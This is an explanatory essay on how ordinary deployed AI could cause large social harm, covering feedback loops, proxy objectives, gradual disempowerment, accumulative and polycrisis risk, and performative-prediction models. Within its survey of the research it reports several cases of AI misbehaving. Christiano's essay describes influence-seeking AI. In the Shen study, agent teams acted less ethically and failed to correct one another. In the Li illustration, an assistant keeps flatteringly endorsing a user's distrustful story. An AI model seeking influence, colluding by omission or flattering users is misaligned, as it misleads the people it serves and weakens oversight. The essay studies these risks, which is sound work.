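# How AI systems already in use could cause large social harm: feedback in markets, media and institutions

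## The claim and the basic ideas behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that finds patterns in data and uses them to predict, choose or write. It now ranks the posts and videos people see, sets prices, trades on exchanges, scores applicants for loans and jobs, and answers questions for more than a billion people. Much of the debate about its dangers concerns criminals who misuse it, or a future machine that outwits everyone and escapes its makers' control. Another line of research concerns ordinary systems that do more or less what their owners bought them for, and what happens to a market, a public debate or a government office when many of them operate there at once, affecting one another and people.

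The claim at the centre of that research has three parts:

1. AI systems already in use can cause large social harm.
2. The harm requires neither superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything) nor hostile intent, human or machine.
3. Small harms, each tolerable alone, can add up to something hard to reverse.

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero. But they expect ordinary AI to amplify existing social instabilities through entrenched discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, weaker social trust and a declining free press. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to threaten human survival.

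Some papers cover outcomes more severe than large social harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes accumulative risk, in which many disruptions compound until a trigger causes collapse. Large social harm is a much easier claim to support, and evidence for it does not automatically support claims about these more severe outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes showing that a harmful mechanism exists from showing that it could end in permanent catastrophe.

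### The systems in question

A ranking algorithm orders posts, adverts or search results, typically by how likely the user is to respond. Pricing and trading software monitors a market and sets prices or places orders. A risk score estimates how likely a person is, for example, to default on a loan or commit another offence. In the simplest case, the software refuses any applicant whose score falls on the wrong side of a cut-off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) finds that bank clerks, recruiters, insurers and courts use such predictions, often without the knowledge of the people affected.

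Large language models (LLMs) are a newer type of AI, trained on text. They can write, answer questions and, when given tools, take actions. An AI agent is a system that takes actions over several steps, such as placing orders, with little human direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, estimated that general-purpose AI had almost a billion users, based on evidence up to December 2025. A year later, the number has passed a billion, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

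That is a large jump in ability, but the claim does not depend on it, because harm also depends on how widely a system is used. A crude score applied to millions of applications can do more damage than a much more capable program that nobody uses.

### Feedback

In a feedback loop, a system's output changes the world that supplies its next input. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than the chosen temperature and off when it is warmer. Each response opposes the change that caused it, so the loop damps disturbances. A loop can also amplify them, as when a microphone is placed beside its own loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a faint noise, the amplifier makes it louder, and the loudspeaker plays it back into the microphone. The noise grows into a howl even though no component is broken and nobody wanted it.

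The outcome depends on the loop's gain, *g*, which is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance. After *n* trips, a disturbance of size 1 has size *g*ⁿ. After 20 trips, it has grown almost sevenfold if the gain is 1.1 and shrunk to about an eighth if the gain is 0.9. Even a loop with a gain below 1 can turn a small, steady push into a large effect. If a new disturbance of size 1 arrives on every trip, the total builds up to 1/(1 − *g*), which is 2 for a gain of 0.5 and 10 for a gain of 0.9.

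Growth also has limits. The howl stops getting louder once the amplifier reaches its maximum output. Damping can overshoot. A radiator that stays hot after the thermostat switches it off heats the room past the chosen temperature, and with enough delay the room swings between too hot and too cold. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) make both points in general terms in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, and prefer to ask where a system ends up. They also explain that the usual labels, "positive" and "negative" feedback, cause confusion because engineers call a damping loop negative, while other writers use the word for any loop with bad results.

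Lending shows how a prediction can create a feedback loop. A lender who judges an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Researchers call this performative prediction, meaning a prediction that changes what it predicts. The lender also learns about repayment only from people who received a loan, so the data used to train the next version of the scoring model won't show which refusals were mistaken.

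In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender system served 1,000 users from two groups of nearly equal size, one of which was less interested in the item on average. Users who did not get the recommendation left, and their replacements came from each group in proportion to its current share. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89, and it stayed at that size. In another run, the system initially underestimated one group's interest. The feedback loop corrected this error because each round of clicks provided better information, so the presence of a loop is not by itself evidence of harm.

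Society also damps harmful feedback. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the best-known accounts of gradual AI harm include only the loops that make matters worse. In these accounts society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. This is a good objection, but it leaves open whether people push back early and strongly enough to bring the gain below 1.

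### Proxies and costs that fall on others

A thermostat works well partly because temperature is close to what its owner cares about. Most deployed AI instead pursues a proxy objective, a measurable target, such as clicks or profit, that stands in for what people want. Baumann describes a widely used American health algorithm that was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical need. Its designers used the cost of care as the proxy. Cost measures what a health system spends on a person, not how ill the person is, so fewer Black patients received the support they needed.

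Optimizing a proxy harder tends to widen the gap between the proxy and the true goal. This is usually called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains when the extra optimization goes from useless to harmful. A proxy score can be treated as the true goal plus an error. Suppose a system keeps only the options with the highest scores. If extreme errors are rare compared with extreme successes, most of those options are good. If extreme errors are more common, they fill the top of the list. Stricter selection then stops helping at first, and in the worst case it lowers the true value of what the system selects. A feed that uses clicks to weed out the dullest posts probably serves its readers well enough, but one that shows only the most clickable posts may not.

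A firm has reason to fix a bad proxy when the damage appears in its own accounts, but the damage often falls on other people. An externality is an effect on people outside a transaction that the price doesn't reflect. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) counts externalities among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy. AI produces many of them. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when a firm's profile of someone is wrong, the person misjudged suffers the harm and may never learn why. The firm has only a weak incentive to prevent the error.

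Neither mechanism requires anyone to intend harm. A manager who buys software that raises clicks or cuts staff time is doing an ordinary job, but the resulting harm falls on people the manager doesn't know.

### One system and the process around it

Much research on AI safety concerns alignment, the effort to make a system pursue what its makers or users intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that problems would remain even if every product were aligned, because each system changes its surroundings once deployed and may compete or cooperate with other systems at large scale. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) argue more generally in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a whole can behave badly even when each part behaves well, so the whole needs its own assessment.

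Experiments with LLM agents support this. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents, set in either a consultancy proposing business solutions or a software team building products. The teams did better on the business goals but worse on ethical conduct. Transcripts suggest that the division of labour contributed to this. Agents with a narrow sub-problem lost sight of ethical constraints on the whole job, and well-behaved agents failed to correct badly behaved ones.

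The study examined lapses inside small artificial firms rather than harm to society. But each of those teams had a shared task. Sellers in a market and ranking algorithms on rival platforms have no shared task, and nobody is responsible for correcting them all. They can also cause problems without interacting. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, a condition called algorithmic monoculture, their errors coincide.

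### How small harms add up

Harm could accumulate even when no single reply from an AI system is a failure. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an imagined user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is kind and plausible, and a reviewer who read any one of them would approve it. But over many sessions the assistant keeps endorsing the same story and learns which explanations the user likes. The paper presents the case as an illustration of a risk and does not claim that it happens everywhere. It adds that details a user shares for separate tasks can reveal far more in combination. It also notes that repetition can help people learn or cope.

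Some of these harms are hard to reverse. Leaked private information can't be made private again, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes that harm as in some sense irreversible. Feedback loops can also get stuck in a bad state, as on the simulated platform where the less interested group stayed at 89 of the 1,000 users. Companies can also come to depend on AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes them replacing human managers with AI, each step justified by time or money saved, because refusing would put them at an immediate disadvantage. Going back alone would be costly for any firm, even if all of them would prefer to go back together.

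### Three tests of control

Loss of control over a social process is a state in which the people affected, and those formally in charge, can no longer see, steer or stop what a market, medium or institution is doing. Each verb gives a test:

- Can people see it? They need to know what the process is doing, and roughly why, in time to act.
- Can they steer it? They need some way to change its direction without shutting it down, and the change has to take hold.
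- Can they stop it? They need to be able to halt it or leave it at a cost they can bear.

The sound engineer at the back of the hall passes all three tests because she can hear the howl, turn down the microphone and, if that fails, unplug it. Social processes rarely have a single place from which someone can monitor and control them like this.

In many cases, the first obstacle is that people cannot see the relevant facts. People cannot observe what a firm has inferred about them, and a regulator cannot observe a model's training data, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes. Slow harms are even harder to observe. According to Li and colleagues, no striking event draws attention to them, their effects mix with those of other causes, and measuring them requires choosing which outcomes to track and for how long, which a simple test of outputs does not.

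Steering depends partly on speed. With AI, a policy change that might take an organisation months can happen in days, while new skills, laws and social norms take weeks, months or years to develop. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) treats this mismatch as a basic feature of deployment. A correction may therefore arrive after the situation has already changed. Dependence also makes stopping difficult, because a hospital or bank that has dismissed the staff who did the work cannot simply switch the software off.

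Nobody ever had complete control of a market or a public debate, so the tests make sense only as a comparison between how well people can correct the process now and how well they could before AI entered it, or how well they reasonably need to. A process can fail a test without causing harm, for example if it is opaque but benign. A firm can also do a great deal of damage while it is firmly in control.

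The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" in another established sense, to refer to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. People can also lose control of a social process even when every AI system in it still follows its owner's instructions and can be switched off.

The same report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. Most of the harm discussed here is systemic, although some of it comes from simpler software than the report covers. As a rough test, harm is malicious use if catching the culprit would end it, and a malfunction if repairing one faulty program would end it. It is systemic if it continues even when everyone acts within the law and every program works as designed, because the cause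 is then how the people and programs interact. Real cases mix these categories. For example, a faulty program does far more damage in an office that has lost the ability to notice faults.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical model or a simulated market shows what is possible under stated assumptions. The group of users shrank in the simulation, but real platforms may not behave that way. A randomised experiment can show cause. Researchers assign people at random to use a system or go without it, so a later difference between the groups comes from the system or from chance, though the result strictly covers only the people and weeks studied. Records of prices, trades, visits or submissions show scale but usually not cause. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who becomes more isolated while using an assistant, which may be contributing to the isolation, responding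 to it, or both. An official inquiry can collect documents and testimony to reconstruct how a failure unfolded and who knew what and when. But inquiries examine failures that have already drawn attention, so they give little idea of how common such failures are. The case is strongest where several kinds of evidence agree about one process, for instance where a loop that appears in a simulation can also be detected in real prices.

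## The argument that ordinary AI can take social processes out of human hands

The argument predates today's AI systems and appears in a 1960 *Science* essay, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things). Wiener worried that people might understand a machine in principle but not quickly enough to step in while it was running. They would therefore need to be very sure that they had given it the right purpose. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* cites Wiener for the warning about purposes. The warning about speed matters more for ordinary AI, because even a simple system can act faster than people can respond.

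The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a modern example in *Human Compatible* (2019). A social media company builds an algorithm that chooses posts and rewards it for clicks. The algorithm can get more clicks by learning what people like, or by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict. Russell suggested that people with extreme views are easier to predict. The algorithm can change people's views without having opinions or any concept of an opinion, because it repeats whatever got clicks before.

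The strength of this incentive depends on how the designers set the reward. Changing people increases the reward for an algorithm that collects rewards over weeks of use, but not for one that only predicts the next click, although the latter may still change people by accident. Russell reasoned about what such a system would learn, and researchers have since tested real feeds in randomised experiments.

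### Harm without a culprit

After an AI failure, investigators usually look for someone who misused the system or for a fault in it. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, argued in 2019 that this misses structural risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) explains structural risk as harm from the way a system reshapes its wider environment. If a company releases a product too early, for instance, an investigator looking for structural causes would examine what its rivals were about to do. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review that began with 1,781 documents, concludes that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. Because the review covers what researchers have written, it doesn't measure how often such harm occurs.

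Also in 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in the essay "What Failure Looks Like" that machine learning makes people better at achieving what they can measure, but much of what they care about is hard to measure. For example, a police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging reports. If AI makes every organisation much better at improving its numbers, Goodhart's law applies to a whole society, and the officials who should notice the problem rely on the same numbers. Christiano called the result a slow-rolling catastrophe. The essay also describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves and eventually cause a sudden breakdown, but those systems are more capable than the ones in the argument about measurement.

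In 2021 Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, went further by focusing on processes rather than individual agents. These processes lead to the same outcome whoever takes part, because if one participant drops out or reforms, another takes its place. Critch's main example is a "production web", in which companies automate their management to act faster, and then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals close faster too. In the version that *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes from a 2023 paper by Critch and Russell, the companies eventually form a closed loop. They make things for one another and no longer need human workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

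No existing company could survive in a loop without people, because every company needs them at some point. But the first step toward such a loop requires only that a firm find a slow, human-run partner inconvenient. Aligning each company's software with its owner's wishes wouldn't prevent this, because each owner wants faster deals.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen bring the argument back to existing AI by borrowing the idea of a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without being a catastrophe itself. A war between great powers is the usual example. They look at AI's effects on information security and on power among states, companies and citizens. In February 2021 the Australian government proposed to make platforms pay for the news they distribute. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened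 to withdraw its search engine from the country. The parties eventually reached an agreement, so the government could still influence the outcome, but with more difficulty than it would have had with a smaller company. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say little about AI's benefits and do not estimate its net effect on risk.

### Sudden catastrophe and slow accumulation

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord describes a true existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks this leaves out another way it could happen, and her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends civilisation or permanently cripples it. The accumulative hypothesis is that many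 smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover.

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local trouble |
| How it spreads | To every important part of society, because the system can reach them all | Through particular clusters of institutions, which then disturb one another |
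| How it develops | Each success makes the AI stronger, and nothing effective pushes back | Resilience wears away, with some recoveries, until a modest shock is enough |
| What governments need | Central oversight of advanced AI and a fast emergency response | Monitors in many sectors who share what they find |

Greenhouse gases are the closest comparison. No single emission matters much, and together they change the climate.

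Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a thought experiment set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER" for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of deepfakes and disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

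The scenario shows how separate harms could combine but gives no probability that they will. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that this account of accumulative risk still relies heavily on attackers, whereas their concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism". The objection is fair, so the scenario gives limited support to the claim that large harm needs no hostile intent. But society's weakened state matters more than the attacker, since a bad enough storm could also bring down a power grid.

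Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, replying that the modern world is far more interconnected. The example given is Covid-19, which grew from a local outbreak into a global crisis of health, trade and daily life. The pandemic showed that a shock can spread everywhere, but the hypothesis also requires a permanent collapse, and most economies recovered.

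### How institutions could stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could permanently lose control of social processes without a crash. Economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They think a second reason is more important, but harder to notice because it has always been there. These institutions cannot run without people, so they have to keep people reasonably well fed, educated and willing to take part.

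Participation works differently in each of the three.

- In the economy, people can buy coffee because they have money, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for more than a century.
- States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey, and guards can refuse.
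- Ideas and customs need people to pass them on. A custom that badly damaged the community that practised it tended to disappear when that community lost out to others, which put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become.

Competition then pushes people out of these processes. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision loses to a faster firm that does not, and governments face the same pressure from rival states. Software is also easy to copy, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards for their workers, but they have few comparable obligations when they use an AI system.

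One of these pressures can begin before AI can do the work. If people expect AI to take over a task, employers stop training staff for it and students stop learning it. The skill then becomes scarce, which makes AI more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, a clear case of performative prediction.

"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say over what the economy produces or what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

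People might hope to use one institution to rescue another, but the paper gives three reasons why this could fail. First, influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape laws and attitudes. Second, a rescue can move the problem instead of solving it. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, citizens can still buy things, but they come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Third, all the institutions face similar incentives to replace people, so they are likely to weaken together.

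The best real-world evidence for this mechanism comes from states funded by oil revenue. These states need less from their citizens, and their citizens tend to take less part in politics. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions that arose partly because the state depended on its citizens can survive when it depends on them less, though the important question is how long.

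### Why correction may come too late

Much of that scenario has not happened yet. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) deliberately assumes a less extreme world, in which no single actor dominates, AI agents don't pursue their goals without limit, and change is slow enough for people to follow, at least with the help of AI tools. AI still becomes much more capable and widespread, and some of the harm comes from people's failure to adapt.

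A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. If *H* measures harm, the claim is that *H*(A and B together) is much larger than *H*(A) + *H*(B). Bales's main reason is that some harms reduce a society's capacity to deal with others, and this can happen in four ways:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and patience. Covid-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks.
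- Wealthy people can buy protection from many harms, so the people with most power to act have least reason to.
- Disinformation and rapid change make it harder to agree on what is going wrong.

Together these show what weakened resilience could mean in practice. The WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A country can absorb one such loss, but it may not be able to absorb one every month while also dealing with mass redundancies. Bales concentrates on scenarios that go badly and sets aside those in which AI strengthens defences or increases what governments can do. The argument therefore shows that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, but gives little indication of how likely one is.

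A society with plenty of spare capacity still has to notice a problem. Slow harms are already hard to see. In October 2026, Li and colleagues argued that current safety work makes them harder to see through trajectory neglect, a tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. A company can reproduce a chatbot's dangerous answer, assign it to a team and fix it, but it can't handle a slow change in how thousands of people use the chatbot this way. Assessors may then examine a sample of answers, find nothing unacceptable, and conclude without further evidence that the system is safe for years of daily use.

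Li and colleagues also hypothesize that conversational AI could tighten the feedback loops familiar from social media. A feed chooses among existing posts, while an assistant can write a new reply to a user's latest objection and, if memory is switched on, use information from earlier conversations. But they point out that advice is often meant to change the user, and that some people feel less lonely after talking to an AI companion.

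### The shared argument

These writers disagree about where the process ends, but much of their reasoning fits into eight premises. Five of them concern AI systems in use now:

1. Markets, media and governments serve people partly because they need people's participation and partly because people can correct them.
2. Organisations use AI to pursue proxy objectives such as clicks and profit, and some of the cost falls on others.
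3. AI systems change the people who use them and react to one another, so harm can arise even when every system does what its owner wants.
4. Some of these changes are too fast, too gradual or too hard to trace for people to correct them in time.
5. An organisation that holds back alone loses ground to those that don't.

If these premises are true of a particular market or institution, people can lose control of it, and large harm can follow. Determining how often this happens requires evidence beyond the premises. Most of the dispute about present-day AI concerns the fourth premise.

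Gradual disempowerment needs three more, and these depend on AI that replaces most human work:

6. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most jobs and decisions, so institutions stop needing them.
7. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.
8. No influence that people keep is strong enough to reverse the loss.

The two groups overlap slightly. For example, AI companies already lobby against some regulation for the sake of future profits, which is a small case of economic power becoming political power. Kasirzadeh's collapse also depends on a different extra condition, that accumulated damage pushes society below some threshold of resilience. That could happen without AI doing most human work, although the 2040 scenario assumes a great deal of automation.

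### "Nobody ever controlled markets or culture"

Prices, fashions and languages come from millions of choices that nobody coordinates. If people never controlled these things, AI can hardly take control away.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that social systems harmed people long before AI. They mention human trafficking, which markets sustain today, and ideologies that led people to genocide. They answer that even the worst systems relied on people, who kept some influence over them, and that systems tended to collapse when they failed to meet basic needs. AI could remove this limit on how badly a system can treat people.

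*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* criticizes the argument for assuming that institutions now work well enough for people to detect and correct problems. If they don't, Kulveit and colleagues have overestimated what people stand to lose, but also people's ability to resist. The objection therefore gives no reason to expect a safer future.

No one controls the market for bread, but competition corrects prices, because a baker who doubles the price loses customers to the baker next door. For AI in use now, a simpler approach is to ask whether that correction still works when software sets the price in both shops.

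### "Technology has usually made people better off"

Mechanical looms, electricity and computers all destroyed jobs, but average living standards still rose. The share of American income that goes to labour stayed stable through a century of automation, which is strong evidence for this objection.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, so people could move to work that machines couldn't do. AI might take over the new work as well. They include a model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages first rise as AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable and then collapse before automation is complete. If that model is right, rising wages in the early years are little evidence that wages will stay high.

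This reply depends entirely on AI that replaces most human work. Bales gives a more balanced account of the nearer future. Automation removes tasks, but it also raises productivity, which increases demand for the remaining work. It creates new tasks too, such as IT support for computers. These effects may outweigh the loss of tasks in the long run, but workers could still have some bad years while they learn new skills.

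The objection is therefore good against forecasts that present systems will cause permanent mass unemployment. It is weaker against the claim about control, because people can grow richer while losing their say over the institutions they live under. Past gains also required political action. The Industrial Revolution brought harsh conditions and exploitation, and workers spent decades fighting for factory laws and the vote.

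### "Institutions adapt, and adoption is slow"

Narayanan and Kapoor make the strongest version of this case. In a guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they stress that a long chain of causes links a more capable AI system to its effects on society. Benefits and harms arise when organisations deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, so individuals, companies and governments have many chances to intervene.

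Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay supports this with historical examples. American steamboat companies, meatpackers and garment factories once competed by cutting corners on safety, because other people suffered the consequences. Regulators made the companies bear those consequences, which ended this kind of competition. More recently, Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and became the leader in self-driving cars, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety was part of the reason for these outcomes, although these are too few companies to prove it.

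Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a case where correction failed. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms. Market forces did not align the platforms' revenue with the public good, and regulators were slow. They explain the difference largely by how easily harm can be traced to its cause. It is easy to see which car hit a pedestrian, but researchers argue for years about whether social media is responsible when teenagers become unhappier. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

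This narrows the disagreement considerably, because both sides can accept that institutions correct harms that are visible, quick and easy to trace. Li and colleagues and Kasirzadeh are writing about harms that are hidden, slow and hard to trace. Assessing an AI system therefore requires working out which kind of harm it could cause, since a reassuring example of one kind is weak evidence about the other.

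In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, and they said the speed of adoption should continue to be tracked. Slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt, but this helps only if they use it. It also offers no protection against software already in wide use, such as ranking algorithms and risk scores.

History partly supports Jedlička's objection that people fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines two decades later, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI so differently that a single worldwide slide into disempowerment looks unlikely.

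The historical examples are less encouraging than they first appear, since Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The gradual accounts also include some resistance. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk shows partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution but expect states with AI surveillance to suppress them. That forecast is questionable, and it leaves out countries that choose not to build such a system. Variation between countries is a better reason for hope, because people can look at other countries and see that things could be different. But that variation will not last if the countries that hold back also fall behind.

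### "The thesis is too loose to refute"

In the relative form of gradual disempowerment, people lose influence even as the economy grows, crime falls and public services improve. The thesis is therefore consistent with both good and bad news, and it would be of little use if no observation could contradict it.

Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that accumulative risk is too complex to track or predict, and replies that complexity is a reason to build better monitoring and simulations. Kasirzadeh adds that a simple story about a machine that turns the world into paperclips is easier to follow but less realistic. This is a reasonable research plan, but it doesn't yet answer the objection because it doesn't specify which results would count against the hypothesis.

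Kulveit and colleagues come closer by proposing to track labour's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of popular content that people create, and the complexity of legislation. If AI spread widely for many years and these measures hardly changed, that would be strong evidence against the thesis. Some of the measures are ambiguous, though. Laws were becoming longer well before anyone drafted them with AI, and an AI system that makes a decision on clear human instructions may not take any control away from people.

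The claims about present systems are much easier to test, provided that they are specific. "AI is eroding our autonomy" is too vague to test, but a study could show whether a particular ranking algorithm makes its users more hostile to political opponents than a chronological feed does. Li and colleagues accept this standard when they say that an assessment must name an adverse outcome and examine its relationship to AI use. They also insist that a harm may exist even if it is difficult to measure. That is true, but anyone who proposes costly rules still needs some evidence that the harm exists.

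### The debate in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, discusses systemic risks under two headings, labour markets and human autonomy. It found no effect on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. It also cited early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. These early effects on workers and users fall well short of showing that people have lost control over an institution.

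Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to a May 2026 essay by the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them about jobs, noting that unemployment in the United States was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable. He disagreed about safety, arguing that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers do not foresee, so governments may have to stop companies from selling some products.

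Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such bans are costly and would work for a few months at most, because other developers soon catch up. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread across the internet, for example, programmers improved browsers, patches and testing without restricting access to computers. But Narayanan and Kapoor call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming and doubt its competence at work such as passing laws, funding defences and coordinating agencies. Their optimism is therefore conditional, because institutions could adapt but those in the United States have not yet done enough.

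The examples in that essay are also mostly about attacks. Software patches and checks on orders of synthetic DNA make sense when somebody is trying to break in or build a weapon. The equivalent is harder to identify for a market that drifts or a public debate that gets steadily worse, which have no attacker to keep out. The 2025 essay does mention protecting the free press and fair labour markets, but those are aims, which people have long pursued with mixed success.

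Jedlička, writing in August 2026, expects open conflict sooner than quiet decline. Groups whose income depends on AI and the people it displaces could form separate political blocs, and fear of advanced AI might cause serious disruption before the technology does. A government that prepared only for a slow loss of influence might handle this kind of harm badly.

The sceptics and the worried largely agree on the need to track how AI is used in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to monitor how people use AI and how it fails, partly because existing incident databases depend on what journalists choose to report. Li and colleagues want studies that follow people and organisations over time. Researchers have begun this work, for instance by searching records of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs of disempowerment.

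## Mathematical models of feedback, shared errors and lost variety

Much of the argument so far rests on three mechanisms simple enough to write as equations: software changes the data it later learns from, many decision-makers share one model, and new models learn from the output of old ones. An equation can give the exact condition under which harm would occur, and that condition often depends on a single number that researchers could try to measure.

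### Predictions that change what they predict

Companies that use predictive software usually retrain it on more recent data when its accuracy drops, because they assume that the world has changed. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied what happens when the model itself caused the change. In their definition of repeated retraining, a company deploys a model, collects the data that people produce while it is in use, deploys the model that would have made the smallest average error on those data, and then repeats these steps. The cycle is stable if it reaches a model that further retraining leaves unchanged.

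The simplest case has one number to predict. Take a bank that, like the lender described earlier, charges more interest when it expects more defaults. If its prediction had no effect, *m* percent of a group of borrowers would default, but each percentage point it predicts adds *e* points to the real rate. The bank observes that rate and uses it as its next prediction:

next prediction = *m* + *e* × last prediction

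Suppose *m* = 1 and the starting prediction is zero. With *e* = 0.5, the next predictions are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and they settle at 2, which is *m*/(1 − *e*). With *e* = 1.2, they are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they keep growing. In the model they pass 100% at the 17th retraining, although a real bank would have stopped lending to the group long before that. So *e* is the gain of this loop, and the loop is stable when *e* is below 1.

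A stable prediction can still cause harm. When the bank predicts that 2% of borrowers will default, exactly 2% do, so the model would pass any audit of its accuracy. But half of those defaults happen only because the bank predicted them.

The general theorem covers models with many parameters and uses three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The smoothness, β, limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change. The curvature, γ, measures how steeply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one. Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, as in the bank example. Perdomo and colleagues also show that each assumption is necessary by constructing cases where retraining never converges if that assumption fails.

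One of their examples has no stable model. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 each time the model is retrained. A navigation app could do the same if every driver avoided a road it expected to be jammed. The road would be empty, the app would then forecast it to be clear, and drivers would fill it again. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such sudden jumps in the outcome are common where decision-makers act on a cut-off. The classic theorem therefore does not guarantee stability for a bank that refuses everyone below a certain score.

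*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the stability condition is easier to meet when some of the data do not react to the model. If a quarter of the bank's borrowers have fixed interest rates, a loop with *e* = 1.2 has an overall gain of 0.9 and converges. But it converges to a default rate of 10%, ten times the rate without any predictions, so a stable loop can still do a lot of damage. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a more extreme case, in which retraining settles on the worst model available.

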